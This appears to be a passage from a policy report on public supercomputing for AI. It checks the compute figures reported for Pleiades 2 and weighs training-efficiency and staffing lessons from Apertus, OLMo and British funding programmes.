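Pleiades 2 reportedly has 100 billion parameters and trained on 80 trillion tokens in a million GPU-hours. By the usual formula, that training would take 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but a million GPU-hours supply only about 1.4 × 10^24 at 40% of rated speed and 3.6 × 10^24 at full speed. The figures are consistent if the model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Otherwise the token count or the GPU-hours must be wrong. The difference also matters legally, because 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP would put the model well above the EU's upper threshold.

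Pleiades 2 also shows why conditions on access matter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warns that public computing can end up subsidising established companies, and recommends exploring conditions for those who use it. Prima Mente is less of a concern because it is a start-up that aims to diagnose dementia, but a million hours would have been enough for a hundred full Gateway awards. If companies had to publish weights or methods in return, academics would benefit from some of that computing, though publication would sometimes be unsafe because of patient data.

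### Apertus and the limits of extra chips

Apertus is the clearest test of what a public machine can do for open models. The Swiss team trained it on Alps, a machine with more than 10,000 GH200 chips, and released it in September 2025. The team estimates that repeating the run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. This implies that the chips would work at about 21% of their rated speed, and the run would take nearly twice as many chip-hours as it would at 40%. Estimates based on 40% are therefore optimistic for a team training at this scale for the first time.

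The project needed skilled staff as well as chips. The supercomputing centre's engineers had to adapt a machine designed for many scientific users to run one very large job, and researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL had to prepare the data, test the design on smaller models and train the finished model to follow instructions.

Apertus's developers published its weights, training data, code and intermediate versions under a free licence. The model covers more than a thousand languages, and about 40% of its training text isn't in English. In its developers' tests, it came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tasks but was well behind Alibaba's Qwen models in mathematics and programming. The gap with the best open-weight models has since grown, and Chinese models such as Kimi K3 are now more capable at programming than the updated Apertus 1.5.

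A lack of computing can't fully explain why Apertus is weaker than DeepSeek-V3, which came out about nine months earlier and used less than half as much training compute. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and more experience training large models. The Swiss team also left out text whose owners had asked AI developers not to use it, which made Apertus easier to defend legally but reduced the data available. Apertus may still be the better choice for researchers studying how training data affects a model, because DeepSeek didn't publish its data.

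The Seattle nonprofit Ai2 trained one version of its first OLMo model, released in 2024, on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, and another on rented Nvidia chips. The two performed almost equally well, so using the public machine did not hurt performance. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 outside the public supercomputers, with less than a fifth of the compute used for Apertus. Public money played little part in Olmo 3, because NSF announced its $75 million share of the project with Nvidia and Ai2 only in August 2025, three months before the release. Ai2 did have a permanent team that had already trained several generations of models and published what it learned each time.

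Most public programmes don't pay for such a team. A Gateway award on AIRR, for example, includes no money. Britain has started to fund people and chips together in a few cases. In June 2026, the government promised up to £60 million and large-scale computing to two new laboratories, led by Oxford and University College London, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. The London laboratory plans to build a new generation of open-source models. In the same month, the AI minister announced funding to give open-source developers access to computing, as Saran (2026) reports in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*.
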